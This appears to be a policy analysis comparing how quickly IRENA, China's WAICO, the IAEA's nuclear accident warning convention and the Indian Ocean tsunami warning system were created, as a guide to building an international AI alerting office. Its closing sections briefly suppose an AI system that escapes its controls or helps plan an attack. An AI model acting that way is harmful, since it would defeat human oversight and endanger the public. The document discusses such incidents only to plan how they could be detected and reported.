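The commission elected Hélène Pelosse, a French official, as interim director-general. It approved a budget of $14 million for 2010, to which the United States had promised about $3 million and Japan almost $2.2 million. By June governments had paid only about $5 million, and the agency froze all spending. An official told Van de Graaf that some governments were withholding money because they were dissatisfied with Pelosse's financial management. IRENA became a legal organization in July, the month after it ran short of money.

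Pelosse resigned on 19 October, less than 16 months after her election. She said the UAE had pressed her to leave because she made gender parity a priority, and accused its government of bugging her phone and office. Scheer, who died a few days before she resigned, had said the agency's administrative committee obstructed her work. A member of that committee rejected the criticism and said Pelosse had made mistakes, such as declaring her opposition to nuclear power on the agency's website.

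The UAE covered much of the shortfall. Amin, a Kenyan with long experience at the UN, took over with broad support from the members and got the agency working again. Roehrkasten and Westphal call the period from 2009 to 2011 "two years in limbo" and think IRENA would not have survived without support from Germany and the UAE. The Preparatory Commission saved time, but it meant the agency had its first crisis before members owed it any dues.

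### When did it start working?

The first Assembly, on 4 April 2011, is the best available date for when IRENA began operating. Van de Graaf calls it the agency's operational launch, and in 2012 Elektor Magazine's *Interview with Adnan Amin, Director-General of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)* described IRENA as having been operational for exactly a year. On that basis, build-up took almost nine months and the whole process about 51 months from the start of Germany's talks. IRENA's own history gives three years because it counts from the Berlin conference.

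In September 2013, however, Roehrkasten and Westphal wrote that IRENA was not yet the main international source of data on renewables and had no well-known annual publication. It had fewer than 100 staff, although Inter Press Service's *ENERGY* (2009) had reported plans for 120 when governments signed the treaty. If IRENA's job was to be the world's reference point on renewable energy, it took more than three years to build up to that role.

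### Large countries that stayed away

The United States, China, India, Japan, Russia, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa did not sign in Bonn. Some IEA members did not want a second energy agency, while China and Brazil worried that IRENA would interfere in their energy policies. Brazil also feared that it would discriminate against large dams and biofuels.

An agency that advises on wind farms can do useful work without these countries. Their absence would be much more serious for an AI alerting office, which would need information from the countries where the leading AI companies operate.

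Creating a second agency also led to distrust and duplicated work. IRENA and the IEA both collected data and analysed policy, but they did not sign a partnership agreement until January 2012. Competition may have helped the IEA. *A place in the sun* (Overland and Reischl, 2020) quotes Urpelainen and Van de Graaf's view that IRENA's creation was "a salutary shock" to the IEA. The IEA upgraded its small renewables unit to a division in September 2008, while governments were still negotiating IRENA's treaty. The timing fits this view, but Van de Graaf warns that a causal connection is difficult to establish.

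### Who joined later

Most of the absentees changed their minds once IRENA clearly existed. India signed in March 2009, and the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia signed that June. Van de Graaf thinks many governments joined because the agency was going ahead anyway and they preferred to influence it from inside. A former deputy head of the IEA told him that joining was also a "fairly inexpensive way" for the new Obama administration to show that it differed from its predecessor on low-carbon energy.

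Some of these late supporters, the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, then worked together to restrict the agency's budget and confine its work to developing countries. Germany had wanted it to serve rich countries too. Going ahead with willing states got the agency founded, but admitting the others later brought back some of the old disagreements.

China joined in January 2014, Russia in 2015 and Canada in 2019. Brazil applied in 2018 but had not completed the process by May 2026, when IRENA had about 170 members. In January 2026 the United States announced that it intended to leave, which IRENA (2026) said it regretted. Under the treaty, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year in which a member gives formal notice.

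## The World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025–2026

In July 2025, China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body outside the UN, to help countries, especially developing ones, obtain and use AI. In July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Going from proposal to signing took just under 12 months, half as long as for IRENA. But four months after the signing, WAICO still seemed to be little more than a signed treaty.

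| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang, China's premier, proposes the organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai |
| 1 November 2025 | President Xi Jinping promotes it at the APEC summit in South Korea |
| 17 June 2026 | Chinese officials say they are speeding up preparations |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 states sign the agreement |
| 30–31 July 2026 | Eight more states sign |
| 6 November 2026 | China ratifies the agreement |
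| 9 November 2026 | China puts the number of founding members at 38 |
| By 18 November 2026 | Russia's government accepts the agreement by decree |

The date of the proposal comes from CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, and the dates of the eight later signatures come from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The 12 months partly reflect the conference calendar. Li made his proposal at one annual World AI Conference, and China held the signing on the eve of the next. Even if the text had been ready in March, the signing might well have waited until July. The fixed date probably also hurried the work, since officials were still stepping up preparations a month before the ceremony, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

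Li's speech is a better proposal date than Xi's 2023 announcement of a Global AI Governance Initiative, because the initiative was a statement of principles. Sweden's letter of 1968 is a poor proposal date for UNEP for the same reason. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, did call WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Counting from 2023 would make the agreement time closer to three years.

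### Signed, in force and working

After signing the agreement, the signatories still had to ratify or accept it. Several accounts nevertheless treat the signing as the founding, which is reasonable politically but not legally. For example, China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) said that WAICO was "formally established" on the day of the signing.

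China's parliament ratified the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The one-sentence decision, which appears in full in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), gives no date for the agreement's entry into force.

Russia followed within two weeks. Its prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement, and its foreign ministry then had to notify China, Vesti reported. China is the depositary, the government that keeps a treaty's official records and receives the other states' ratifications. A state's acceptance does not normally count towards a treaty's threshold until the depositary receives notice of it.

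Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian news report, said that the agreement enters into force on 26 November 2026. It gave the same date for the Russian decree, so the date for the agreement is probably the decree's, given by mistake. The decree could take effect that day even if the agreement did not.

The agreement's legal status and the number of ratifications it requires are unconfirmed, but it was probably not yet in force in mid-November. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) quoted the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman on 9 November as saying that China was the first to ratify. Unless other states quietly approved the agreement in the following days, only China and Russia had done so by mid-November. Two would be a very low threshold for a treaty with 38 signatories; IRENA's treaty required 25. A notice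 from the depositary would confirm whether the agreement is in force.

WAICO was not yet operating either. The spokesman said it was still in preparation and that China would push for it to start. A fair start date for its work would be the day its secretariat runs its first training course or joint project. Courses that China runs on its own should not count, even if China presents them as part of the same effort.

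Set-up had therefore taken at least four months and was not finished. At IRENA's pace, WAICO would open in December 2027 and start working around September 2028, more than three years after Li's speech. China could easily beat that pace if it lends the organization staff and offices before the treaty is in force. So far, though, ratification has been only slightly faster than IRENA's. China took almost four months to ratify an agreement it had proposed itself, and the United Arab Emirates, the first to ratify IRENA's treaty, took nearly five.

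### One sponsor

China did most of the work that governments usually divide among themselves. It proposed the organization, prepared the founding, hosted the signing, offered the headquarters and became the depositary. Germany did much of this for IRENA too, but it left the choice of headquarters for later. WAICO's agreement names Shanghai as the headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so the founders did not have to argue over the location. They may still argue over regional offices, as Kazakhstan has already offered to host one for Central Asia.

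China also seems to have controlled the drafting. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that the charter's details were "still under wraps" after the proposal. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reported that no country formally announced that it would join before the signing. By contrast, any UN member could ask for changes to the AI Panel's terms, which took 17 months to agree.

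A government that disliked WAICO's text could decline to sign without delaying the others, though China would have one fewer signatory. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference, so most delegations went home without signing. Thailand's prime minister, for instance, spoke at the conference, but Thailand was not among the 37 states that had signed by the end of July.

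It is less clear who will pay for WAICO. China has promised help to developing countries in general, not to WAICO specifically. An AI-generated summary on the website of Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, lists 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. If all the training places were divided equally among WAICO's 37 members other than China, each would get only about 27 a year.

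Still, a sponsor that is clearly willing to spend makes signing easier, because a small government can expect to gain something without first working out what it will owe. Once the Council meets, members could find it harder to agree on the organization's own budget and each member's share of it. WAICO's host is rich, however, and could cover a shortfall, as the United Arab Emirates did for IRENA.

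### A thin structure and an easy mandate

WAICO will have a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. The Council can later create working groups and subsidiary bodies, and it can admit other states or organizations as observers.

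This left the founders with little to settle before signing. When SESEC wrote, after the July signatures, the founders had not finished choosing WAICO's leaders or working out how to run it. As with UNAIDS, they may have agreed quickly partly because they postponed some arguments. If those arguments come up during set-up, the 12 months will understate how long it took to reach agreement.

The organization's work falls under three priorities:

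- It will help countries build their capacity to use AI, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
- It will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage open-source development.
- It will support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact.

None of these requires a member to disclose anything, inspect anyone or restrict what its companies do. That helps explain why 38 governments, many without a large AI industry, could accept them within a few months.

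The mandate may have become easier over the year. In July 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said the new body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business. By the time the agreement was signed, capacity building came first. It is hard to tell whether China changed its plans or only its emphasis. The agreement still aims to reduce AI's risks and promote safe and ethical AI, and guidelines could come later.

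### Who is missing

SESEC names 37 founding states: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). None belongs to the G7 or the EU, and India and South Korea are also absent. A 38th founder joined later, but the Chinese spokesman who gave the new total did not name the state.

The first 37 members still represent a large part of the world. A Chinese government-linked centre estimated that they cover nearly half of its territory and population, SESEC reported. The population figure looks a little high, since ordinary estimates put it closer to two fifths, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

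China is also one of the two leading countries in AI, so WAICO includes a state that has the technology. The other, the United States, is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seems unlikely to join soon. It voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI Panel, a body with far less power to embarrass it than an organization based in Shanghai.

Most of the large countries that first stayed out of IRENA joined later, which gives China some hope. But Germany led the effort to create IRENA, and the United States had no rivalry with Germany like the one it has with China. If G7 governments ever joined WAICO, they would probably reopen questions the founders avoided, such as how much influence the host should have.

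### An open body or a Chinese one?

China presents WAICO as open to any state. On the day of the signing, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that WAICO would help countries, especially in the global South, benefit equally from AI, according to 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that WAICO strengthens these countries' voice in AI governance. Guterres attended the signing and said more cautiously at the conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table".

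There is a good case for this. Rich countries have written many of the existing principles on AI, and a government in Zambia or Laos may care more about getting trained engineers and affordable computing power than about another declaration. The UN's own AI bodies offer useful discussion and scientific advice but train few engineers.

Critics suspect that China wants to set the rules. SESEC points out that most of the members have limited technology, compares WAICO with China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. SESEC has an interest in raising this concern because it works for organizations that compete with China over standards, but the concern is plausible. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems and then finds suppliers through a platform in Shanghai will tend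 to adopt Chinese technical standards even if nobody requires it to.

Open-source models weaken the argument somewhat, since a country can run and modify them without depending on the company that made them. WAICO has not done anything yet, so the criticism concerns what it might do. The Council's voting rules, the nationality of the first head and the share of non-Chinese suppliers on the platform would be much better evidence than either side's speeches.

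Both accounts could be true, though. A poor country could get cheap and useful technology from WAICO and become more dependent on China in the process. It might reasonably think this worthwhile if the alternative is going without the technology.

### What it means for AI warnings

None of WAICO's three priorities includes warning governments about AI emergencies. The only warning system in China's package, Mazu, is for bad weather.

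The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could add an alerting group without a new treaty. That would save the time needed to negotiate one, but the group would still need information on which to base its warnings. A single sponsor can quickly gather governments, because dozens of countries that build no advanced AI would still want to know about an attack or a runaway system that could reach them, but the sponsor cannot supply all the information itself. If an emergency began at an American company, WAICO would have no member with authority over that company and might learn of the emergency from the news. The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents.

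WAICO would in principle be better placed to respond to an emergency that began in China. But its staff would have to warn 37 other governments about a failure at a company in the country that hosts them and may provide most of their funding. China might allow this. A written duty to report would help, but including one would have made the agreement take much longer to sign.

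## Two warning systems built after disasters, for nuclear accidents and tsunamis

Including a written duty to report does not always delay an agreement. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments negotiated an agreement with such a duty in about four months, and it became binding a month later. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, countries around the ocean began receiving interim warnings in about three months. In both cases an existing organization took on the new work, and one might do the same for AI.

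The full services took much longer. The nuclear agency dates its 24-hour warning point to 2000, and the Indian Ocean had no regional tsunami centres of its own until 2011.

### The nuclear accident convention

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. In 1986 it had 113 member states.

| Date | Step |
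|---|---|
| June 1982 | Experts at the IAEA recommend that neighbouring states agree in advance on how to report accidents |
| January 1985 | The IAEA publishes guidelines on reporting |
| 26 April 1986 | A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, explodes |
| 21 May 1986 | The IAEA's Board asks for a draft treaty |
| 21 July to 15 August 1986 | Experts from 62 states write it |
| 26 September 1986 | The IAEA's members adopt the Convention on Early Notification and start signing it |
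| 2 October 1986 | The IAEA tells members it can do its part provisionally |
| 27 October 1986 | The convention enters into force |
| 1988 | The IAEA sets up an emergency response system |
| 2000 | It opens a 24-hour warning point |
| 1 February 2005 | It opens its present emergency centre |

The official text of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) gives the dates of adoption and entry into force, and the IAEA brochure *Prepared to Respond* gives the years 1988 and 2000.

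Agreement took just over four months if the Board's request counts as the proposal, or about two weeks longer if the count starts on 5 May, when the G7 leaders called for a reporting treaty. The Board also arranged a special session of all members for September, which gave the experts a deadline.

The founders made it very easy for the convention to enter into force. It needed the consent of only three states, and a government could consent just by signing if its own law did not require ratification. Three did so on the first day, which began the 30-day wait before the convention took effect. Most countries with nuclear power plants also promised to observe it voluntarily during those 30 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). IRENA's treaty, which needed the consent of more states, took 17 months to enter into force.

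### What states must report

The experts' draft, printed in IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), sets out who has to tell whom:

- The government responsible for the plant or activity must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and any state that the accident may physically affect, what happened, when and where.
- It must then promptly send the details it has, such as the assumed cause, the amount of radioactive material released, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public. It must update these as the situation develops.
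- The IAEA must forthwith pass the first notice to its members, to the other parties and to any other state at risk. It sends the later details to members and parties that ask for them.
- Every party, and the IAEA itself, must keep a contact point available at all times.

"Forthwith" does not set a deadline in hours. The duty also applies only to governments, so a company that runs a reactor has no direct obligation to the IAEA under it.

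A government must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. France and Italy worried that this left too much to the country where the accident happened, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*. Switzerland wanted governments to report any accident that made them take steps to protect their own population. The Netherlands asked for something similar in September, and the conference referred the idea to the Board to discuss later.

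The critics had a good case. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said the Soviet Union had been slow to disclose Chernobyl because officials did not grasp the scale of the accident or realize that contamination would spread beyond the country. A government could make the same mistake under the convention and still believe it was complying. The Swiss trigger would have avoided this, because a government knows when it has evacuated its own citizens.

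The US State Department defended the vague wording, telling GAO that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data and that a fixed definition could discourage frank and early reports. That is a reasonable objection to a numerical threshold, but it does not really answer the Swiss proposal, which needed no calculation.

Governments also reached agreement by leaving out nuclear weapons. Many experts wanted the convention to cover every nuclear accident, but Iran's expert said two countries had blocked this. As a compromise, one article lets states report other accidents voluntarily, and the five nuclear-weapon states promised to do so. The UN's AI Panel similarly excludes military AI.

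A reporting government can also ask others to keep its information confidential. Argentina's expert complained that this clause had started as a promise to use the information only to protect people's health, and warned that it could make it harder to pass warnings on. AI companies would probably ask for at least as much secrecy.

### The text that already existed

The experts who met in July 1986 could draw on IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which called for reports of releases that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The guidelines also recommended contact points that could be reached at any hour and listed the information to send in an emergency. The convention's list is much the same, with a few additions such as the assumed cause.

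The Board told the drafters to take the guidelines into account, according to *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, an article that autumn by IAEA staff members Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh. This let the experts spend more of their four weeks on what the guidelines had not settled. The guidelines were non-binding advice for neighbouring states making their own arrangements. They gave the IAEA no central role and did not cover weapons. Sweden's expert called the convention's scope one of the most important questions the meeting had discussed.

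It is hard to say how many weeks the guidelines saved, because the shock of Chernobyl and the September deadline also made people work faster. But the guidelines were published 31 months after the experts' recommendation in June 1982. Even if a motivated group could have done that work in three or four months, it would probably have missed the special session if it had started from nothing.

The companion treaty shows that a prepared text is not enough to make governments agree. On the same day, the IAEA's members adopted a second convention, on emergency help after a nuclear accident, which also drew on earlier guidelines. The United States had tried to get governments to negotiate such a treaty between 1981 and 1984 but failed because, GAO reported, many countries thought it would intrude on national matters and were content with non-binding advice. After Chernobyl, governments that had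 resisted for three years agreed within months.

Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the subject back to even older texts, including an IAEA plan of 1959 for helping members after an accident and model agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. Several European neighbours signed agreements with each other from 1977 onwards. But Collins and colleagues described a tendency to leave guidance unused because people assume they will probably never need it.

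The 1985 guidelines also failed their first test. The Soviet Union was listed as attending the 1984 meeting that drafted them, although an IAEA official told GAO that the Soviets had not taken an active part. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded, 15 months after the guidelines came out, the Soviet government still took nearly three days to disclose the accident. Asked what difference the convention would have made, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". An obligation is stronger, but Shcherbina's explanation suggests that it might not have been enough.

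The agreement took 51 months if counted from June 1982 instead of May 1986. As with UNEP, much of the slow work came before the formal proposal. That preparation was also a response to a disaster, since Asculai and Collins trace two earlier IAEA documents to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American power plant.

### From a three-person unit to a 24-hour centre

The IAEA started helping before it had any formal role. In the first weeks after the accident, its staff contacted radiation authorities in most European countries to work out which areas were affected, according to *The Annual Report for 1986* (IAEA, 1987). Six days after the convention's adoption, Blix told members that the agency had an internal structure it could adapt and that they should address all notices to him, according to a two-page note, *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted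 at the Special Session* (IAEA, 1986).

Set-up therefore took six days, or one month if counted until the convention became binding. But in April 1987, GAO found that the agency's emergency unit had only three people and that officials had no detailed information on how the agency would carry out the conventions or what funding it would have. The officials thought the agency needed better communications and data processing to handle the messages it might receive.

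The IAEA set up its emergency response system in 1988, issued an operations manual in 1989 and opened the 24-hour warning point in 2000. The convention had required a contact available at all times since 1986, so the IAEA presumably had someone on call at night before 2000. It is unclear whether that person could have done much more than forward a message. Build-up took at least 13 years if the system counts as working only from the day the warning point opened, but it may have taken no time if a telephone and a duty officer are enough.

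The present centre opened more than 18 years after governments adopted the convention, but nobody spent all that time building it, so the gap is a poor estimate of how long such a centre takes to build. In *Incident and Emergency Centre*, the IAEA attributes the decision to create it to the growing use of nuclear technology and to fears that someone might use radioactive material maliciously. Governments could have paid for a larger centre in 1987 if they had wanted one, but a legal duty to keep a contact point does not oblige anyone to fund a good one.

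The centre now has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to the IAEA. Each year it responds to about 40 events and runs roughly ten international exercises, which are useful practice because large accidents are rare. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the centre stayed in full response mode for 54 days. During the response it also launched a new message system to replace two older ones. The new system had been in development since 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*.

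### The Indian Ocean before 2004

The Pacific has had a tsunami warning centre since 1949. The United States opened it in Hawaii after a tsunami killed more than 150 people there in 1946. In 1965 UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, through which governments cooperate on ocean science, set up a group to coordinate warnings among Pacific countries. The Indian Ocean had no similar centre or group.

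Some people had asked for an Indian Ocean warning system. In 1998 Smith Dharmasaroja, a former head of Thailand's weather service, warned that a tsunami could strike the country's west coast, and officials accused him of scaring off tourists. In 2003 Phil Cummins, a seismologist at the Australian government's geoscience agency, urged the Pacific group to extend its system to the Indian Ocean, and the group agreed to study the idea.

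Large tsunamis were much rarer in the Indian Ocean than in the Pacific, and few people there had seen one. Several governments were poor and dealt with floods, cyclones and disease every year. Their reluctance was understandable, but the most basic protection would have cost very little.

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people in 14 countries. The Pacific centre detected the earthquake and, within about 15 minutes, sent out a bulletin correctly informing Pacific countries that they were in no danger. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India and around seven to reach Somalia, but the centre's staff had no list of officials to call in those countries. Phone calls to officials with the authority to clear beaches could have saved many of the people on the more distant coasts.

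### Interim warnings and a slower handover

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2004 | The tsunami strikes |
| 6 January 2005 | Leaders meeting in Jakarta call for a regional warning system |
| By early April 2005 | The Pacific centre and Japan's weather agency send interim warnings |
| Late June 2005 | UNESCO's oceanographic commission creates a coordination group for the Indian Ocean |
| 3–5 August 2005 | The group first meets, in Perth |
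| 28 June 2006 | UNESCO announces that an initial system is running |
| 12 October 2011 | Centres in Australia, India and Indonesia take on regional warnings |
| 31 March 2013 | The Pacific and Japanese centres end their interim service |

The two outside centres could start quickly because they already had instruments, trained staff and a night shift. They still needed people to warn, so the commission asked each government to name a contact who could take a message at any hour. The nuclear convention has a similar arrangement. The centres began sending bulletins before the coordination group existed, and no treaty obliged anyone to take part.

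Deciding who would run the permanent service was harder. Thailand offered to host a regional centre, but ministers who met in Phuket in late January 2005 could not agree on one location. India, Indonesia and Australia wanted centres of their own. Governments eventually settled on three regional centres, which send forecasts to national authorities. Each government keeps the sole right to warn its own public. The compromise avoided a fight like IRENA's over where to put a headquarters, but it meant building three centres and checking that their forecasts agreed.

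When UNESCO announced the initial system, 26 countries had a national centre to receive warnings. Less than three weeks later, on 17 July 2006, an earthquake south of Java caused a tsunami that killed more than 600 people. The international part of the system worked, and the Pacific and Japanese centres sent bulletins to Indonesia before the waves arrived. But the beaches had no sirens and hardly anyone there got the message, so the bulletins made almost no difference to people on the coast.

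Equipment also wears out. When a tsunami struck the Indonesian city of Palu in 2018, none of the country's 22 warning buoys had worked for years.

### Three speeds

Measured from each disaster, the main stages took very different amounts of time:

| Stage | Nuclear accidents | Indian Ocean tsunamis |
|---|---|---|
| Interim service | 5 months | about 3 months |
| Legal duty to report | 6 months | none |
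| Initial system | about 2 years | 18 months |
| Permanent service | about 14 years to a 24-hour warning point, almost 19 to the present centre | almost 7 years to the regional centres |

The intervals used for the other bodies fit these two cases less well, because neither created a new organization. For the Indian Ocean system, agreement took almost six months from the Jakarta meeting, or about 21 months from Cummins's proposal in 2003. Set-up, which ended with the coordination group's first meeting, took about another month. Build-up, counted from that meeting, took almost 11 months to reach the initial system and 74 months to reach the regional centres.

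The interim services are the most encouraging result for a planner, because they suggest that an organization with staff on duty could add a basic alert function in a few months, at least after a disaster has removed most political objections. The two cases offer much less evidence about how fast governments would act before a disaster. Governments could have acted early on nuclear accidents from 1982 and on Indian Ocean tsunamis from 2003 at the latest, but neither effort had produced a working system when the disaster came.

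### Would the same approach work for AI?

Tsunami centres can detect an earthquake on the other side of the world without needing anyone to give permission or admit that it happened. The waves travel through the earth, and instruments in many countries record them and share the data within minutes. The first readings can be wrong. The Pacific centre initially estimated the Sumatra earthquake at magnitude 8.0, which implies about a forty-fifth of the energy it released.

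Radiation is also hard to hide once it spreads. On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation hours before the Soviet Union announced the accident.

AI has no equivalent of the Forsmark alarm. If a company's system escapes its controls or helps someone plan an attack, the first evidence will usually be in that company's logs, where a foreign government cannot detect it from across the border. The victim of a cyberattack may notice it before the AI company does, but may not know that an AI system was responsible, or which one, and finding out could take days.

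For nuclear accidents, though, the difference is smaller than it first looks, because the formal warning still depends on a government deciding to send one. Countries share radiation measurements through an IAEA database, but the agency says in its brochure that this is "not an early warning system" and does not report unusual readings automatically. Still, a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to detect it within days, whereas a government or company that hid an AI incident might keep it secret for months.

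Nuclear reporting also relies on a domestic reporting system that AI mostly lacks. The 1985 guidelines assumed that every plant had an emergency plan with set categories, and that its operator would alert the national authorities under that plan. The authorities could then tell neighbouring countries. An AI alerting office would likewise need companies to report to governments, and governments to report to the UN. Some jurisdictions have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, but companies and governments have no shared scale for severity. The experts of 1986 could not agree on a threshold even for radiation, which anyone can measure in agreed units.

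An AI office could copy parts of the two systems that do not depend on sensors, such as a contact list, a standard form and a rota of people to answer the telephone. Governments could prepare these before an emergency. The Swiss trigger might also adapt well. A government could promise to report any AI incident that made it activate its own emergency plans, so officials would not first have to judge the danger to other countries.

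Detection would have to come from somewhere else, such as a legal duty on companies to report, protection for employees who speak up, or outside inspectors with access to the companies' systems. Each would need national laws or the companies' consent, so putting it in place could easily take longer than setting up the office.

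## What the fast cases had in common

None of the nine cases was fast from start to finish. UNEP opened quickly but was slow to produce its first regional programme. UN Women opened within six months, but only after years of argument. It therefore makes more sense to ask what shortened each stage than to look for a single cause of speed.

Governments tended to agree quickly when someone had prepared a modest proposal, and bodies tended to open quickly when their staff were already at work. Neither condition did much to shorten the build-up.

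| Case | Route | Proposal | Mandate | Opening | Working | Agreement / set-up / build-up (months) | Inherited | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP | Assembly resolution | March 1972 | 15 Dec 1972 | 1 Jan 1973 | 4 Feb 1975 | 9 / 0.5 / 25 | Conference staff | UN budget and donors |
| UNAIDS | ECOSOC resolution | 14 May 1993 | 26 July 1994 | 1 Jan 1996 | mid-April 1996 | 14 / 17 / 3.5 | WHO's legal status and part of its work | Donors |
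| UN Women | Assembly resolution | 9 Nov 2006 | 2 July 2010 | 1 Jan 2011 | June 2011 | 44 / 6 / 6 | Four bodies | Mostly donors |
| Digital office | Secretariat office | 1 April 2024 | 24 Dec 2024 | 1 Jan 2025 | by 4 Feb 2026 | 9 / 0.3 / up to 13 | Envoy's office | UN budget |
| AI Panel | Assembly resolution | 1 April 2024 | 26 Aug 2025 | 12 Feb 2026 | by 6 July 2026 | 17 / 5.5 / 5 | Nothing | Existing UN budgets and donors |
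| IRENA | Treaty | Jan 2007 | 26 Jan 2009 | 8 July 2010 | 4 April 2011 | 24 / 17 / 9 | Nothing | Members, especially the UAE |
| WAICO | Treaty | 26 July 2025 | 16 July 2026 | not by mid-Nov 2026 | not yet | 12 / over 4 / none yet | Nothing | Unclear, probably China |
| Nuclear accident warnings | Treaty, run by an existing agency | 21 May 1986 | 26 Sept 1986 | 2 Oct 1986 | 2000 | 4 / 0.2 / at least 159 | The IAEA | The IAEA |
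| Indian Ocean tsunami warnings | Decision of UNESCO's oceanographic commission | 6 Jan 2005 | late June 2005 | 3 Aug 2005 | 28 June 2006 | 6 / 1 / 11 | Pacific and Japanese centres | Governments running the centres |

The two warning systems did not create new organizations, so the typical figures below cover only the other seven cases:

- Agreement took a median of 14 months, with a range of 9 to 44.
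- Set-up took a median of almost six months, with a range of eight days to 17 months. WAICO has not finished, but the median for all seven will be between 5.5 and 6 months however long it takes.
- Build-up took a median of 7.5 months, with a range of 3.5 to 25.

The median time from proposal to working body was 35 months. Adding the medians for the three stages gives only about 27 months, which is too optimistic because nearly every body was slow at one stage or another. The digital office was the quickest at 22 months or less, and UN Women took 55.

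Seven bodies are too few to support any statistical inference, and with seven possible causes, one could find an explanation to fit almost any result. Some of the working dates, such as UN Women's, are also generous.

### Staff already at work

People were already doing related work in the four cases with the shortest set-up times: the IAEA after Chernobyl, the digital office, UNEP and the Indian Ocean system.

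Bodies that inherited staff or a programme were not always set up faster. UNAIDS succeeded an AIDS programme at WHO, which also hosted the new body, yet it took 17 months to set up, as long as IRENA, which inherited nothing. UN Women took over the staff of four bodies and needed six months to open, while the AI Panel inherited no staff and needed five and a half.

Speed seems to have depended on how much the founders changed. UNEP and the digital office kept the same head and much the same staff, so the change was largely legal. UN Women had to combine four staffs, and UNAIDS had to recruit its own while six agencies negotiated over who would control it. An existing body probably saves time only if its people can continue similar work under the same head.

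Existing bodies can also slow agreement, because each has defenders. Agreement on UN Women, which merged four of them, took the longest of all the cases.

Johnson's *The Making of Global Governance* examines a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organizations and finds that the staff of older organizations helped to create about 65 per cent of them, including most of those founded since the 1950s. Such involvement is too common to explain by itself why a few bodies were set up quickly.

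Johnson uses UNAIDS as an example and writes that states were largely limited to rubber-stamping what the six agencies' staff had launched. That fits the 14 months of agreement fairly well, but not the following nine months, which governments spent arguing over board seats.

Staff can also keep an idea going until a government wants it. In 1985, UNEP officials set out to create an international body on climate change, but the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states opposed them. By 1987, Johnson writes, the Reagan administration had drawn up its own proposal for what became the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and other states quickly accepted it.

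### Deadlines and drafts

Most of the quick agreements were tied to a fixed date. The IAEA's members had a special session in September 1986, UNEP's founders had the Stockholm conference, and China wanted a signing at its annual AI conference. The December budget session helped the digital office.

But the slow cases had deadlines too. Campaigners wanted governments to agree on UN Women by September 2007, and the Assembly's president later aimed for June 2010. The proposed UN Environment Organization had the Rio+20 summit as a deadline and still failed. A deadline seems to work mainly on governments that already want to agree, or that would be left with nothing if they didn't.

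A date can also hold a body back, as the planned opening day may have done for UNAIDS.

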